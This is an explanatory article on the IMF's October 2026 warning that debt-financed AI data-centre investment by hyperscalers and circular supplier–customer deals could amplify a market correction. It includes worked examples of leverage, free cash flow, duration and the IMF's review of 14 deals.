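# The IMF's October 2026 warning about debt-financed AI investment

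## What the IMF said in October 2026

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is an organisation of 191 countries that monitors the world economy, advises governments and lends to those in financial trouble. In October 2026 it warned about the debt financing the boom in artificial intelligence (AI). Technology companies were borrowing large sums to build data centres, which house the specialised chips that run AI models. The IMF feared that AI companies might earn less than borrowers and lenders had assumed, and it advised policymakers to contain the borrowing.

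The IMF issued the warning mainly in its *Global Financial Stability Report* (GFSR), a twice-yearly assessment of risks to the world's financial system. According to the preface to an earlier edition, the report aims to assess "key vulnerabilities" and highlight policies that could help prevent crises. A vulnerability in this sense is a feature of the financial system that turns a moderate loss into a large one. In the April 2025 foreword, the IMF wrote that the GFSR's role is "not to predict future shocks" but to identify what would amplify them. In the April 2026 foreword, it gave examples: borrowed money, close ties between institutions, and liquidity mismatches, which arise when an institution owes money that creditors can demand quickly but holds assets that are slow to sell. So the October warning is mainly about how bad a fall in AI-linked prices could become, and does not forecast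 one.

### Capital spending, bonds and leverage

Capital spending is the money a company spends on long-lived assets, here mostly buildings, chips and power equipment. A company can fund it with cash from its business, by selling new shares (equity), or by borrowing. Large companies often borrow by issuing bonds, which are tradable loans. The buyer lends the company money, and the company pays interest and repays the loan on a set date. Because investors can resell bonds, their prices change from day to day. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys at today's price, so it rises when the price falls.

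The credit spread is the extra yield a borrower pays over a safe government bond of similar maturity. If a ten-year government bond yields 4 percent and a company's ten-year bond yields 5 percent, the spread is one percentage point. A widening spread usually means investors have become more worried about the company's ability to pay.

Leverage is the use of borrowed money to buy assets, and it enlarges both gains and losses on the investor's own money. Suppose an investor buys an asset for 100, using 80 of debt and 20 of their own money. If the asset falls 10 percent, to 90, the investor still owes 80 and has only 10 left, a loss of 50 percent. A 10 percent rise would have earned the investor 50 percent. Ignoring interest, the percentage change in the investor's money is the percentage change in the asset multiplied by the ratio of the asset's value to the investor's money, which is 5 in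 this example. A 20 percent fall leaves the investor with nothing, and the lender loses money if the asset falls further.

In the same example, leverage also amplifies the shock. After the fall to 90, the owner's assets are worth nine times the owner's own money. If the lender insists on the old ratio of five, the loss of 10 forces the owner to sell 40 of assets to repay debt, which leaves 50 of assets, 40 of debt and 10 of own money. When many leveraged owners hold the same asset, those sales push its price down further and the process repeats.

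### From Singapore to Bangkok

The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, raised the subject before the GFSR appeared. At a forum in New York on September 20, she listed AI investment among the risks to the world economy, alongside stubborn inflation and the rising cost of servicing debt (Xiong, 2026, *IMF chief says world economy faces multiple risks despite resilience*).

On October 7, Georgieva spoke in Singapore ahead of the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt and regulate AI*, covered the speech for the Associated Press. Georgieva expected investment in AI to exceed the relative scale of spending on railroads, electricity grids and telecommunications networks, and she pointed to a lag between the spending and the benefits. If earnings fell short, she said, "hyperscaler leverage" and the world's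 large holdings of US shares could "turn a disappointment into a far-reaching shock". Hyperscalers are the largest operators of data centers, usually counted as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

Georgieva also described a benefit of the boom. According to IANS's *IMF warns of AI, energy and debt crosscurrents* (2026), she contrasted a "positive demand shock from AI" with the damage from scarce and expensive energy, with oil at around $100 a barrel. She told governments not to assume that AI's productivity gains would let them avoid hard decisions about their own debts.

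The IMF released the GFSR's first chapter, *Beneath the Resilience: Rising Risks, Unresolved Vulnerabilities*, in Bangkok on October 13. The schedule in the IMF's *Coming Soon* (2026) lists two earlier chapters, one on hedge funds (October 6) and one on the tokenization of financial assets (October 8). *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, by two IMF officials, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), summarised the first chapter's findings the day it was released. Markets had held up, corporate earnings were strong, and the IMF raised its forecast for world growth in 2026 by 0.1 percentage points to 3.1 percent that same day, as 耿 and 刘 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*.

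Two days later, Georgieva (2026) published an essay under her own name, *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*. It gave the much-repeated figure that hyperscalers' share of investment-grade bond issuance (bonds from borrowers whom rating agencies judge unlikely to default) had risen from under 1 percent to 10 percent in two years. In her severe scenario, a fall in the market cascades through leveraged and interlinked AI companies, and "the losses could spread around the world" because investors in many countries own AI assets. Finance is one part of the essay's broader argument that governments should prepare for AI while adopting it, which also covers jobs, taxes, skills and electricity.

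### The three risks

The IMF identified "three salient risks ahead", a phrase that Nick Beams quotes from the GFSR in the World Socialist Web Site's *IMF report details a financial system with rising risks and vulnerabilities* (2026). They are:

- an AI correction, meaning a sharp fall in the prices of shares and bonds linked to AI;
- a jump in government bond yields, which renewed inflation or worry about public finances could cause;
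- cyberattacks on banks, payment systems or the technology companies that serve them.

None of the three necessarily threatens financial stability by itself. According to the GFSR, they become systemic "if they are amplified by underlying vulnerabilities". For the AI correction, 耿 and 刘 name two such amplifiers, rising leverage and the concentration of many investors' money in the same assets.

The other two also affect the AI correction. Investors value a company by discounting its expected future profits, counting a dollar due in ten years as less than a dollar today. Higher government yields increase that discount, and Vamvakidis and Wu include AI-related assets among those whose prices would fall. The effect should be strongest for companies whose profits lie far in the future, as they do for much of the AI industry. Yields had already been rising. In *IMF*, an article for the Swedish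 business site Realtid, Colliander (2026) reported from the GFSR that 14 of 33 major central banks had raised their policy rates since the second quarter, compared with two in the first. On cyberattacks, Georgieva wrote that an unsettling incident involving a leading AI model could reduce confidence in the industry.

### Productivity or profits

Some press reports instead described the danger as borrowing outpacing productivity gains. That wording appears to come from a news agency, IANS. Its article *IMF warns AI boom could spark market turmoil* (2026), published on October 16, the day after Georgieva's essay, opened by saying that markets could become unstable if investment, corporate borrowing and profit expectations "run ahead of actual productivity gains". IANS did not put those words in quotation marks; they are its paraphrase. On October 17 The Sentinel, an Indian newspaper, ran a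 shortened version, *AI Investment Surge Could Spark Global Financial Risks, Warns IMF*. Its opening sentence left out profit expectations and described investment and borrowing that "outpace actual productivity gains".

In Georgieva's scenario, the trigger is financial: AI developers, the companies that train and sell AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, report revenue or earnings well below what investors expected, and share prices fall. She discusses productivity elsewhere in the essay as a long-term benefit, writing that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to growth over the next decade, though such transformations "rarely happen overnight". The GFSR describes a similar trigger. Vamvakidis and Wu write of AI investment and profitability faltering, and Caixin's *IMF预警金融稳定三大风险* (2026), a dispatch from Bangkok, describes weaker investment and profits that do not last.

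AI could raise productivity, the amount an economy produces for each hour of work, without helping AI companies repay their lenders, because they must repay from their own cash and the gains may go to others. If competition forces these companies to sell their services cheaply, their customers may become much more productive while the owners of the data centers struggle to pay interest. Hedgeweek's *IMF warns of AI correction and rising bond yields*, which summarises a Reuters report on the GFSR, includes among the IMF's concerns growing evidence that AI development may need less capital than investors had anticipated. Cheaper AI would help productivity but could hurt a company that had borrowed to build more capacity than the market turned out to need.

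Still, the IANS paraphrase has some basis. Businesses will keep paying for AI only if it makes them more productive or increases their sales, so in the long run AI revenue depends on those gains. But interest and repayments fall due on fixed dates, while the gains come only after companies reorganise their work, a lag Georgieva stressed in Singapore. For example, a productivity boom in 2035 would not help a company that has to refinance its debt in 2029.

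### The profitable core and the weaker firms

The IMF separates AI borrowers into hyperscalers, which have large established businesses and can sell investment-grade bonds, and financially weaker AI companies, which rely on others for money. The GFSR reviews 14 deals between AI companies since 2023. According to Colliander, most of the equity in these deals came from hyperscalers and went to financially weaker firms, which promised to buy services and chips in return. Georgieva describes the same pattern, writing that hyperscalers invest in the laboratories that build the most advanced models and that those laboratories buy data center capacity from the hyperscalers.

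The IMF argues that the deals connect the hyperscalers at the core to the weaker firms, so the risk is not limited to the weaker firms' lenders. If a weaker firm gets into difficulty, the hyperscaler that invested in it holds shares that are worth less and may never get the purchases it was counting on. Vamvakidis and Wu add that the debt built up in such deals would lose value. Hyperscalers' free cash flow, the cash from operations that remains after capital spending, is also falling quickly, according to Colliander. That leaves them less able to absorb a partner's failure. The IMF's published summary does not say that a hyperscaler is likely to default.

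### How the IMF's view changed

A year earlier, the IMF had worried mostly about prices. Its October *Global Financial Stability Report* (2025) said the valuations of risk assets, such as shares, had "again become stretched", meaning they were high by the measure of the IMF's own models. The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025) highlighted the weight of a few companies in the US market. The IMF also wrote that an abrupt correction could force investors to unwind their leverage, but borrowing by AI companies was not its main worry. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, told Reuters that companies were paying for the AI boom mainly with equity, and argued that a correction therefore need not spread to the financial system. Colliander recalls these remarks as a contrast with the new report.

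By April 2026 the IMF was looking at the debt more closely. The table of contents for that edition (IMF, 2026) lists one box on the financing that data centers require and another on hyperscalers' balance sheets and the risk that their equipment becomes obsolete. The IMF wrote that AI investment could slow significantly if the war in the Middle East persisted, which would hurt firms that depended on circular financing (deals in which a supplier funds a customer that commits to buy from it), but that "the impact on financial stability appears modest currently". In October the IMF listed an AI correction among the three main risks, this time triggered by disappointing AI investment and profits rather than by the war.

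Gourinchas's reasoning helps to explain the shift. When a company funded by equity fails, the loss stops with its shareholders, but debt passes losses on to lenders, who may have borrowed themselves. His reassurance depended on the boom being funded mostly by equity, so the rise in bond issuance weakened it. On this reading, the IMF applied the same theory to a boom that now relied more on debt.

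The IMF saw AI investment as both a source of risk and an offset against the energy shock, and the GFSR still credited it with cushioning the effects of the war. *从对冲力量到风险源*, an article by 张 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, overstated the change when it argued after the Singapore speech that the IMF had reclassified AI investment from an offset to a source of risk. The Bank of England had voiced concern before the IMF did, pointing in July to borrowing in the stock market and to the AI giants' growing bond sales, as Colliander notes.

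Georgieva returned to the subject on November 19, in a television interview in Shenzhen. She said enthusiasm for AI had become "way too high", according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Sees More AI Market Correction as Debt Risks Rise*. The IMF did not see "a major correction" at that point, but she expected the market to correct "perhaps a little bit more".

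## Hyperscalers and the investment-grade bond market

The hyperscalers are the strongest borrowers in the AI boom. Their older businesses, such as advertising, software and cloud computing (renting out computing power online), bring in large amounts of cash, which for years paid for their data centers. By late 2025 this was changing. MUFG's *Financing the AI Supercycle* (2025), a set of charts from the Japanese bank, described a move from "self-funded expansion" to "sustained reliance on capital markets".

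Hyperscalers are borrowing because data centers cost so much. A company that spends more on data centers than its businesses bring in can draw down its savings, pay less to shareholders, sell new shares or borrow. Selling shares gives away part of any future profit, which existing owners will not want to do if they expect AI to be profitable. Bondholders get only the agreed interest, and a company with a high credit rating can fix a fairly low rate for decades. But it owes that interest whether or not the data centers earn anything.

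### When spending exceeds cash flow

A company with positive free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) can save the surplus, repay debt or pay shareholders, while one with negative free cash flow must draw on savings or raise money from outside. Interest coverage, which is operating profit divided by interest, measures how easily a company can pay the interest on its debt. At a coverage of 10, operating profit could fall by 90 percent and still cover the interest.

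The table below shows a hypothetical company that pays any surplus to its shareholders and borrows to cover any shortfall. Amounts are in billions of dollars. Lenders charge the company 5 percent interest, except on what it borrows in year 5, for which they charge 6 percent. The interest column gives a full year's interest on the debt at the end of each year.

| Year | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Debt | Interest | Operating profit | Interest coverage |
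|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 2.5 | 80 | 32 |
| 2 | 110 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 2.5 | 80 | 32 |
| 3 | 120 | 150 | −30 | 80 | 4 | 80 | 20 |
| 4 | 130 | 190 | −60 | 140 | 7 | 80 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 90 | 190 | −100 | 240 | 13 | 40 | 3.1 |

In year 3 capital spending overtakes operating cash flow, and the company borrows 30, then another 60 in year 4. By then its debt has nearly tripled and its interest coverage has fallen from 32 to about 11, although nothing has gone wrong with the business. In year 5 revenue disappoints and profit halves. The company has already ordered 190 of equipment, so it borrows 100 just as lenders want a higher rate. Coverage drops to about 3 because profit has fallen while interest has risen.

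This barely shows up in profit at first. When a company buys a chip, it pays at once, but accountants spread the cost over the years the company expects to use it. The faster chips age, the larger the yearly charge. In year 4 the invented company therefore reports a profit of 80 but a free cash flow of minus 60. This is also how the hyperscalers can report healthy profits while their free cash flow shrinks.

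If the company could cut its year-5 spending to 90, it would borrow nothing, its interest would stay at 7 and its coverage would be 5.7. So the danger depends a good deal on how much planned spending a company can still cancel.

Spending at Alphabet, Google's parent company, already exceeds its cash flow. Alphabet spent $132 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026, and its quarterly free cash flow deficit widened, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026). It expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion for the full year. That leaves $63 billion to $73 billion for the last quarter, compared with an average of $44 billion per quarter in the first nine months.

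### Spending and bond sales in 2026

According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier and 22 percent more than in the previous quarter. Fitzgerald's table of their forecasts for all of 2026, in billions of dollars, shows when planned spending increased. The January figure for Microsoft is an estimate.

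| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in July | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The four companies raised their plans by roughly $80 billion in the first half of the year and then left them almost unchanged. Microsoft blamed its October cut on late deliveries of computing capacity from other companies, so the cut was not a sign of caution. The four had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, and their forecasts imply that they will spend about as much in the fourth quarter as in the third. In December 2025, MUFG forecast that the hyperscalers would spend $602 billion in 2026, and these four alone now expect to exceed that by about a fifth. Morgan Stanley expects the total to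 pass $1 trillion in 2027, according to Zawya's *Global AI debt issuance to top 500bln in 2026* (2026).

Borrowing has grown faster still. The IMF's central figure is that the hyperscalers' share of global investment-grade bond issuance rose from under 1 percent in 2024 to 10 percent in 2026 (Stan, 2026, *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*). Georgieva added "and growing" when she cited it. Stan writes that the companies' falling free cash flow makes debt "increasingly necessary".

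Hyperscalers' one-tenth share covers only new bonds sold in a period, not all the investment-grade debt that investors hold, most of which was issued in earlier years. A few years of issuance at this pace would raise their share of the total, especially because many of their bonds will not fall due for decades.

Eufinger and Sakasai, writing for the Spanish business school IESE, cited a larger estimate, that AI-related debt made up roughly 30 percent of net new investment-grade supply in the US dollar market. That estimate counts more borrowers than the five hyperscalers, covers only dollar bonds, and subtracts the bonds that companies repaid. Subtracting repayments makes a new borrower's share look bigger, because a company that has only just begun to borrow has little to repay.

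Eufinger and Sakasai put the five hyperscalers' bond sales in 2025 at more than $100 billion, over three times the average of the previous five years. Prior (2026) reports in *Big Tech's AI Borrowing Binge Hits Record Levels* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had sold roughly $194 billion more by early August 2026, nearly twice what the five hyperscalers sold in all of 2025.

MUFG expected the hyperscalers' own cash flow to cover $1.4 trillion, or about half, of the $2.9 trillion in worldwide data center spending from 2025 to 2028. It expected private credit (loans from investment funds and other nonbank lenders) to cover $800 billion and corporate debt to cover only $200 billion. The hyperscalers sold more than $200 billion of bonds in the first 20 months of that period. The comparison is rough because companies also sell bonds for other purposes, but it suggests that the public bond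 market is funding far more of the spending than MUFG expected.

Alphabet, though cash-rich, has become a regular borrower. In August it sold $25 billion of bonds and told investors it would now borrow in the US market twice a year (Dina, 2026, *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out*). Its latest quarterly filing lists $45 billion of notes in dollars and $35.8 billion in other currencies, according to EconoTimes. If these amounts cover the same nine months as the $132 billion of capital spending, Alphabet borrowed about 60 cents for every dollar it invested. On November 2 it began selling euro bonds in seven parts with different terms. It had already raised €9 billion from euro bonds in May.

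Tallies of "big tech" borrowing can overstate the amount that goes into AI, because some of the bonds fund other things. Mark (2026), in *Apple, Google, and Microsoft issue massive bond sales to fund AI expansion*, included Apple's $7.5 billion sale of November 5 in the AI borrowing spree, but also reported that Apple wanted the money to strengthen its cash position and repay debt. Apple is not usually considered a hyperscaler either.

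### What lenders charge

The credit spread is the only part of a hyperscaler's bond yield that reflects lenders' doubts about the company. The rest follows government yields, which rose a good deal in 2026. Around the start of October, the yield on ten-year US Treasuries (US government bonds) reached 5.34 percent, its highest since 2002, and the 30-year yield reached 5.69 percent, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). Dina reported that Alphabet had to pay higher yields in August, but the increase may have come from Treasuries, so it does not by itself show that lenders trusted Alphabet less.

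Better evidence comes from the prices of companies' existing bonds. Lotfi Karoui, a credit strategist at the bond manager PIMCO, identified six bond sales over the previous year that were larger than investors had expected. In each case the borrower's existing bonds fell unusually around the announcement, according to 钛媒体's *Pimco：几无证据显示AI发债会对美国国债产生直接排挤效应*, a Chinese news item from September. Karoui concluded that the market had not fully priced in the size or timing of the sales. A bond's spread widens when its price falls and the prices of similar government bonds do not, so the falls he describes are what one would expect if lenders were becoming harder to satisfy.

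The market for default insurance moved the same way. A credit default swap pays out if a borrower defaults, and its price rises when investors worry more about that. The price of Meta's swaps reached a record after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the company would bet even more heavily on AI, according to *报道：AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收*, a Wallstreetcn article by 杨 that cites Bloomberg. A record price can still mean a small chance of default, and Meta had not missed a payment, but its promise to spend more worried its lenders.

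Two more precise but unconfirmed figures come from The Culled Criterion's *IMF Maps Circular AI Financing Into the Investment-Grade Bond Market* (2026), which lists its author as "AI-Assisted Editorial Staff" and attributes both figures to the IMF. According to the article, the five hyperscalers paid nearly $6 billion of interest in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the amount a year earlier. It also reports that their spreads have widened since April by about 30 basis points (0.3 percentage points) more than those of the wider investment-grade index. An extra 30 basis points would add $30 million a year to the interest on a new $10 billion bond.

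Both figures are plausible, and neither would be alarming by itself. Interest of $6 billion a quarter is less than 3 percent of what four of the five companies spent on capital projects in the third quarter. For borrowers this large, a slightly higher rate matters less than how much they borrow and whether they can keep borrowing when investors are nervous.

### Competition with government bonds

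Hyperscalers and governments both sell many bonds that take decades to mature, and they compete for some of the same buyers. Pension funds and life insurers, for example, owe payments far in the future and want bonds that pay out over a similar period. If a pension fund buys a 30-year Alphabet bond instead of a 30-year Treasury, the government has to find another buyer and may have to offer a higher yield.

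The amount of money raised is a poor measure of this pressure, because a long bond exposes its owner to much more risk than a short one. Duration captures the difference. It measures roughly how many percent a bond's price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. For a bond that trades at its face value and pays interest once a year, with yield *y* and *n* years to run, the formula is:

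duration = (1 − (1 + *y*)^−*n*) / *y*

At a yield of 5 percent, a two-year bond has a duration of about 1.9, a ten-year bond 7.7 and a 30-year bond 15.4. If yields rise by one percentage point, the two-year bond loses about 2 percent of its value and the 30-year bond roughly 15 percent.

Duration-weighted issuance multiplies the amount of each new bond by its duration and adds up the results. By this measure, $10 billion of 30-year bonds counts as much as $20 billion of ten-year bonds or about $83 billion of two-year bonds. The total estimates how much interest-rate risk investors have to take on, which limits their demand for long bonds.

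Goldman Sachs has found that a handful of hyperscalers and data center deals make up a very large part of the investment-grade market's duration-adjusted issuance, according to FXStreet's opinion piece *The AI boom is starting to look like a credit bubble* (May 2026). This measure gives more weight to longer bonds, so a borrower that favors them has a larger share of it than of ordinary issuance. For example, if hyperscalers sold $10 of every $100 of new bonds, with an average duration of 10, and everyone else's bonds averaged 5, the hyperscalers' weighted amount would be 100 and everyone else's would be 450. The hyperscalers' share would then be 18 percent instead of 10.

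Concern about the effect on governments grew over the summer. In August, many investors and analysts agreed that AI borrowing was straining the market's ability to absorb debt, according to National Mortgage News' *AI is driving up treasury yields* (2026). A month later, Campbell (2026) wrote in *What long-end crowding on the yield curve means for the Fed* that long-dated Treasuries faced more competition as technology companies relied more on debt.

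*Big tech, big debt* (Vaz Cruz, 2026), a post on the European Central Bank (ECB) blog, discusses American technology companies' bond sales in the euro area. According to Euractiv's *L’afflux d’obligations tech américaines pourrait faire grimper les coûts d’emprunt en Europe*, ECB economists warned in the post that these sales could raise European governments' borrowing costs by reducing investors' demand for public debt.

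Vamvakidis and Wu explain that governments may be more exposed to such competition than they used to be because central banks, which bought huge amounts of government bonds after the 2008 financial crisis, are reducing their holdings. Governments now rely more on buyers who care about price and will switch to a company's bond if it offers a better return.

### How much AI has raised government yields

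Marc Seidner, a chief investment officer at PIMCO, said that AI-related bonds, most of them long-dated, are now numerous enough to compete with government bonds for investors' money, but are not yet the main reason for higher yields. *IMF全球金融稳定报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, reported his remarks alongside the IMF's Global Financial Stability Report. The IMF's account of the rise in yields supports his view.

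The IMF attributes the rise in ten-year yields since the start of the Middle East conflict to higher expected short-term interest rates and a higher term premium, according to 后 (2026), in *IMF：全球金融稳定面临三大风险，主权债收益率急剧上升*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Investors expected short-term rates to rise because energy prices had pushed up inflation and central banks were likely to respond. The term premium is the extra return investors demand for holding one long bond instead of a series of short ones, and the IMF linked its rise most clearly to government deficits and debt. It mentioned AI bonds as a further source of pressure, but said only that they might compete with government bonds for buyers.

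Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, according to The News International. They attributed most of that fifth to investors' expectations that AI will make the economy grow faster, since faster growth usually brings higher interest rates. On these figures, AI borrowing accounts for less than a tenth of the rise in yields.

Karoui tested whether AI bonds were crowding out Treasuries by checking whether Treasuries weakened when a company borrowed more than investors had expected. He looked at Treasury yields, the term premium and swap spreads, which compare Treasury yields with the fixed rate in interest-rate swaps and help to show whether investors have too many government bonds to absorb. He found very little evidence of crowding out. He did accept that heavy investment in AI adds to the economy's total demand for savings,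 which could raise interest rates whether companies pay for the investment with bonds or with cash. In June, *KI-Anleihen sind nicht schuld am Renditeanstieg in den USA* (2026) had reported PIMCO's similar view that the rise in long-term Treasury yields had causes other than the hyperscalers' boom.

Karoui's finding is good evidence that surprise bond sales do not push up Treasury yields much, but weaker evidence about the steady flow of bonds that investors already expect. Alphabet has announced that it will borrow in dollars twice a year, so investors can allow for those sales months ahead. Any effect on Treasury yields would build slowly and be hard to separate from that of inflation and government deficits. The ECB economists' warning could hold for the euro area even if Karoui is right about the United States, since he studied only Treasuries.

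The cause of the higher yields also affects how bad an AI correction would be. If yields are high partly because investors expect AI to speed up growth, disappointment about AI should lower them, which would limit the fall in share and bond prices. This would not happen if yields are high because of inflation or government debt. ING estimates that inflation and government debt explain most of the rise, so AI shares might fall while borrowing was still expensive.

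### How safe the debt is

One reason for calm is that, according to 后, the IMF found the companies at the core of the AI industry had so far stayed profitable, which had eased the pressure on their share valuations. The Culled Criterion also describes the hyperscalers' interest coverage as comfortable and mentions their cash reserves. By a rough calculation, the interest is small relative to planned investment. At an assumed rate of 5.5 percent, the $194 billion of bonds that four companies had sold by early August would cost them about $11 billion a year in interest, while Alphabet alone plans to spend about 18 times that much on capital projects in 2026.

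Investors also remain willing to lend. They placed about $115 billion of orders for Alphabet's $25 billion bond sale in August, according to Dina. Orders somewhat overstate demand, because investors who expect to receive only part of what they ask for tend to ask for more. Even so, a company that receives orders for more than four times the amount it wants to borrow is in no immediate danger of losing access to the market.

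The case for worry is based on where these numbers are heading. In the invented example, coverage of 11 in year 4 would have satisfied any lender, but one bad year cut it to 3. The real companies' reported debt also leaves out some of what they have promised to pay, because leases and guarantees can keep data center borrowing off their balance sheets. Several hyperscalers also own stakes in AI developers, and those stakes would lose value in such a year.

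Hyperscalers could respond by cutting their spending. That option is their lenders' best protection, and a borrower that needs new loans just to pay its interest does not have it. But the hyperscalers' spending is other companies' revenue, so a cut large enough to reassure bondholders would reduce the sales of chipmakers and builders, and probably their share prices too. In April, the IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) named the hyperscalers' capital spending as one of the things supporting the previous six months' rally in share prices.

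The five companies also differ in strength. FXStreet described Oracle as one of the largest names in the investment-grade market when weighted by risk, and a diversified bond fund may hold more of such a company's debt than its investors realize. Many funds follow an index that weights each borrower by its outstanding debt, so the more a hyperscaler borrows, the more of its bonds these funds buy. Someone who owns a broad share fund and a broad bond fund, and expects the bond fund to hold up when the share fund falls, may find that both depend on AI.

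Bondholders can lose money even if the company makes every payment on time. If the spread on a 30-year bond with a duration of 15 widens by one percentage point, the bond loses roughly 15 percent of its value. An insurer that holds the bond to maturity can ignore the loss, but a fund whose clients want their money back may have to sell at the lower price.

PIMCO's trading is consistent with this distinction between default and loss of value. The firm has argued that AI borrowing does little harm to Treasuries, yet it has become choosier about AI bonds. According to 杨, it sold about half of its holdings in two very large financings for data centers linked to Meta and Oracle while prices were still high, and it declined to join several other deals this year. But it recently bought $4 billion of a large SpaceX financing that will support the company's AI business.

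## Deals in which suppliers finance their own customers

Some of the money that hyperscalers raise goes to companies that buy from them. An AI developer may need tens of billions of dollars of computing power years before its sales can pay for it. A cloud company or chipmaker that wants the order can provide part of the money, an arrangement called circular financing. In April 2026 the IMF wrote that such deals had become more common since 2025, with the same companies acting as one another's customers, investors and financiers.

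### How a circular deal works

A typical deal has five steps.

1. A supplier, such as a cloud company, buys new shares in an AI developer. The developer gets cash it never has to repay.
2. Lenders add debt. They are more willing to lend because shareholders take the first losses, and because a rich shareholder might help again if the developer runs short.
3. The developer signs a revenue commitment, a contract to buy the supplier's computing power or chips over several years.
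4. The supplier adds the contract to the revenue it expects. It cannot record a sale until it delivers, but it can report the signed order as backlog, which investors use to forecast its growth.
5. The developer spends the cash on the first deliveries, and the supplier records revenue.

Such a deal can look better in the supplier's accounts than in its bank balance. If the supplier pays $10 billion for shares in the developer, and the developer spends all of it on services that cost the supplier $4 billion to provide, the supplier reports $10 billion of revenue and $6 billion of profit. It now owns shares in the developer, but its cash has fallen by $4 billion. Free cash flow doesn't show this fall either, because it includes the $10 billion the developer paid for services but excludes the share purchase, which does not count as capital spending.

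None of this is improper if the shares are worth $10 billion, because the supplier has received equal value for its services. If they are worth only $3 billion, the supplier has in effect given the developer a large discount and reported the full price as revenue. The IMF warned in April that companies in these arrangements might simultaneously report "inflated revenues", which could push share prices too high.

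As evidence, it pointed to several large technology companies whose market value rose sharply in 2025 on the day they announced deals with AI developers such as OpenAI. This alone is weak evidence of inflated valuations, because shares normally rise when a company wins a big order. The evidence would be stronger if the rise in market value exceeded any profit the order could plausibly bring.

The IMF also studied seven listed companies at the center of these deals: Alphabet, Amazon, AMD, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Their shares gained about 12 percent on average between early September and the end of December 2025. IMF staff used a statistical model to remove the movements of the wider market, and attributed 7 of those 12 percentage points to the shares' growing tendency to rise together. In their simulations, strengthening this tendency produced higher gains in good times and deeper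 falls after bad news. The 7 points do not measure the effect of the deals themselves, because the shares would also move together if investors were reacting to the same news about AI.

### The IMF's review of 14 deals

The table shows the IMF's totals for the money in the 14 deals it reviewed for the October report, as given by Vamvakidis and Wu and Stan. It also shows the same amounts scaled down to a deal with $10 billion of equity.

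| | Total for 14 deals ($ billion) | Per $10 billion of equity ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | 300 | 10 |
| Debt | 650 | 21.7 |
| Part of that debt owed by the firms receiving the money | 320 | 10.7 |
| Revenue commitments | 1,400 | 46.7 |

In April the IMF cited a projection of $3.4 trillion for AI-related capital spending through 2029. The commitments equal about two-fifths of that, but the comparison is rough because some contracts may run beyond 2029 and many cover services rather than equipment.

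On November 16, EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth* reported that the IMF put circular financing at just over $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt. The equity and debt in the October review total $950 billion, 68 percent of it debt, so the November figure is probably an updated or rounded version of the same sum. It counts the money that investors and lenders put in, while the $1.4 trillion is the amount customers promised to buy.

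The customers in these deals got about $300 billion of equity and owe about $320 billion of the debt, $620 billion in all. Even if they spent all of it on the $1.4 trillion of promised purchases, it would cover only 44 percent. The other $780 billion has to come from elsewhere, such as sales to their own customers, other investors or later loans.

On the IMF's totals, most of the promised spending depends on money from outside the deals, so the deals do not simply circulate the same money, as critics often claim. This is reassuring if the developers' sales grow fast enough to provide the outside money, but otherwise the suppliers are expecting revenue that nobody has yet funded.

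The firms receiving the money do not owe the other $330 billion of debt. The borrowers could be the suppliers themselves or separate companies that own the data centers. The borrower's identity matters because a hyperscaler can repay a loan from its other businesses, while a company that owns a single data center relies on its tenant's rent.

### What the totals can hide

According to Stan, the IMF looked at publicly disclosed deals. Its totals are too low because they omit private arrangements. The IMF calls the leading investors in these deals "hyperscalers", a term that may cover more companies than readers assume. In April it applied the term to ten companies, including Apple, IBM and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, but not to Nvidia, which is among the best-known investors in its own customers.

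The IMF does not explain in its published summary how it counted the amounts within each deal, and adding up announcements can mislead in several ways.

Many investments are paid in stages. A company that announces an investment of "up to" $10 billion may pay $2 billion at signing and the rest only when the developer reaches agreed targets. A tally of announcements would then include $8 billion that has not been paid. Staging protects the investor, who can stop paying if the developer misses those targets, but the developer may lose its funding just when it needs it.

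Commitments differ in how firmly they bind the customer. Some contracts require payment whether or not the customer uses the computing power. Others let the customer delay, reduce or cancel its purchases, and some take effect only once the supplier has built a data center. A letter of intent may not bind anyone. Even a strict contract is only worth what the customer can pay, and a supplier that sues a bankrupt customer has to share what is left with the other creditors.

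Double counting can also inflate the total. If a developer commits to buy $10 billion of computing power from a cloud company, and the cloud company orders $6 billion of chips to provide it, adding the two contracts gives $16 billion of commitments, even though the developer will pay only $10 billion. Both contracts also depend on the developer, so its failure could eliminate all $16 billion of expected revenue.

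The length of the schedule also matters. Spread over five years, $1.4 trillion is $280 billion a year, and over ten years it is $140 billion a year. A developer with fast-growing revenue will find the slower schedule much easier to meet.

Staged payments, loose commitments and double counting would make the totals too high, while omitting private deals would make them too low. The totals alone don't show which effect is larger, so they are best read as a rough measure of scale.

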